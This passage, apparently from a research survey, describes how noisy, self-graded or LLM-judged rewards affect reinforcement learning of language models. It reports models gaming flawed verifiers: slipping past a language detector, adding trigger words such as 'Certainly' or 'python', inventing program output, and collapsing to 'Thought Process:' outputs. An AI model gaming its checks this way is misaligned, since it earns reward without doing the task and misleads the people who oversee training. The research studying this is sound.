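The protection disappears as the model becomes more consistent. If seven of the eight attempts give 12 and one gives 7, all eight rewards are false. In one longer run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the observed reward kept rising. On large training sets, this and similar self-grading methods eventually collapsed, by roughly 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings.

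The damage may not show up in average accuracy. Across three models, accuracy stayed level or rose while the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7% that they couldn't solve before.

An outside check helps because it doesn't share the model's mistakes. When researchers required a computer-checked proof of the majority answer, training worked about as well as with true answers. In one comparison, the average score over nine benchmarks was 35.4% with the proof requirement and 35.6% with true answers. In another study, true labels for 20% of problems also prevented collapse, but only when researchers chose those problems deliberately rather than at random.

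### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* tested systematic errors by building them into an otherwise perfect verifier. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on sums with decimal numbers. The models got about 20% of these sums right at first and about 90% after training with correct rewards.

| Verifier's error | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Random errors at moderate rates | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
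| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower learning, then the model drops the format |
| Rejects right answers in English | Much slower learning |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Accuracy stalls |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stalls |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Accuracy collapses |

The models learned to get past even the verifier that rejected English. Qwen answered in Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both models still had to get the sum right to earn a reward, so accuracy eventually improved.

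False positives removed that requirement. With the verifier that accepted approximate answers, nearly every answer earned a reward by about step 50. The groups then contained only rewards of 1, so all the advantages were zero and learning stopped.

The two trigger words had very different effects because each came with a different way of answering. Models that learned to use "Certainly" mostly went on to do the sum properly, while those that learned to use "python" wrote a short program and made up its output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for correct rewards.

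The researchers measure this difference by a trigger's conditional advantage, the average advantage that answers containing it would have under a perfect verifier. Accuracy stalled when common triggers had a positive conditional advantage and collapsed when they had a negative one. Rare triggers with a negative advantage tended to disappear, because training on correct rewards made them even rarer before the model could learn to exploit them.

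We cannot predict this from the error rate or $J$. Suppose 5% of a model's wrong answers contain a trigger word. The false-positive rate is then 5% and $J$ is 0.95, so if the errors were random, the model would learn almost normally. But an answer with the trigger word always earns a reward, while a real attempt at the sum earns one only when it is right. As the model uses the word more often, the false-positive rate rises towards 100%. A lower error rate can even do more harm. In one experiment, accuracy ended up lower when the verifier accepted approximate answers only above the right answer, or only below it, than when it accepted both.

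Using a perfect verifier at one step in ten was enough to reduce a stall to a delay, but preventing collapse required using it at every second step. The models usually still kept the trigger and learned to combine it with a correct answer.

Models have also found such triggers in verifiers that nobody had deliberately broken. In experiments that Gupta and Joshi summarise, a language model judge tended to accept answers that began like reasoning. After training against this judge, 94% of the model's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

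### Why leaky code tests did little harm

Consistent false positives don't always lead to collapse. Many programming problems come with too few tests, so the same wrong programs always pass. Gupta and Joshi report a preregistered experiment on short Python problems that compared training on the original tests with training on stricter tests. The original tests raised the reward during training by 8.37 points, but the two versions differed by only 0.20 points on held-out problems.

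When the researchers inspected programs that had passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones, about half were wrong, and in the other half the stricter tests were at fault. But the false rewards didn't become more common over 800 steps of training, and models produced the same wrong programs before any training.

The likely reason is that each gap in the tests applied to one problem. A program that fails on an empty list may pass the tests for one task, but the same mistake earns nothing on a task whose tests include an empty list. The false rewards from these gaps were therefore concentrated on a few prompts, whereas the answer "Thought Process:" earned false rewards on every prompt.

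Plesner and colleagues' results on the same Python problems suggest that the choice of verifier matters more than the task. They replaced the tests with a language model judge that predicted whether each program would pass. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge led to a best score of 87.1%, close to the 90.0% from real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 70.4% and then fell while the judge's marks kept rising. Both judges accepted over 90% of correct programs, so the damage probably came from accepting incorrect ones. The comparison had only one run per judge, so it can't show which false acceptances the model exploited.

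### Disagreements that remain

Differences in the kind of noise explain much of the apparent conflict between these studies, though some results don't fit this explanation. Random errors with a positive $J$ weaken the training signal without reversing it, wrong answer keys reverse it on some prompts, and triggers let the model earn reward without doing the task.

The most disputed one comes from Shao and colleagues, who also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on completely random rewards. These have a $J$ of zero, yet accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Zhu and Kang's discovery of correct answers among the wrong keys can't explain this, because random rewards don't use a key. Gupta and Joshi list three competing explanations:

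- Clipping may strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, and this model tends to reason in code, which happens to work well.
- The model may have seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could complete 54.6% of them word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.
- Stronger models may benefit from such training whatever the reward, since some models from other families also improved.

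The theory also can't explain why Llama collapsed at a noise level that Qwen tolerated, because it has no term for the model family. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most used mathematics problems. The apparent tolerance of random noise may therefore partly reflect what Qwen models had learned before the experiments.
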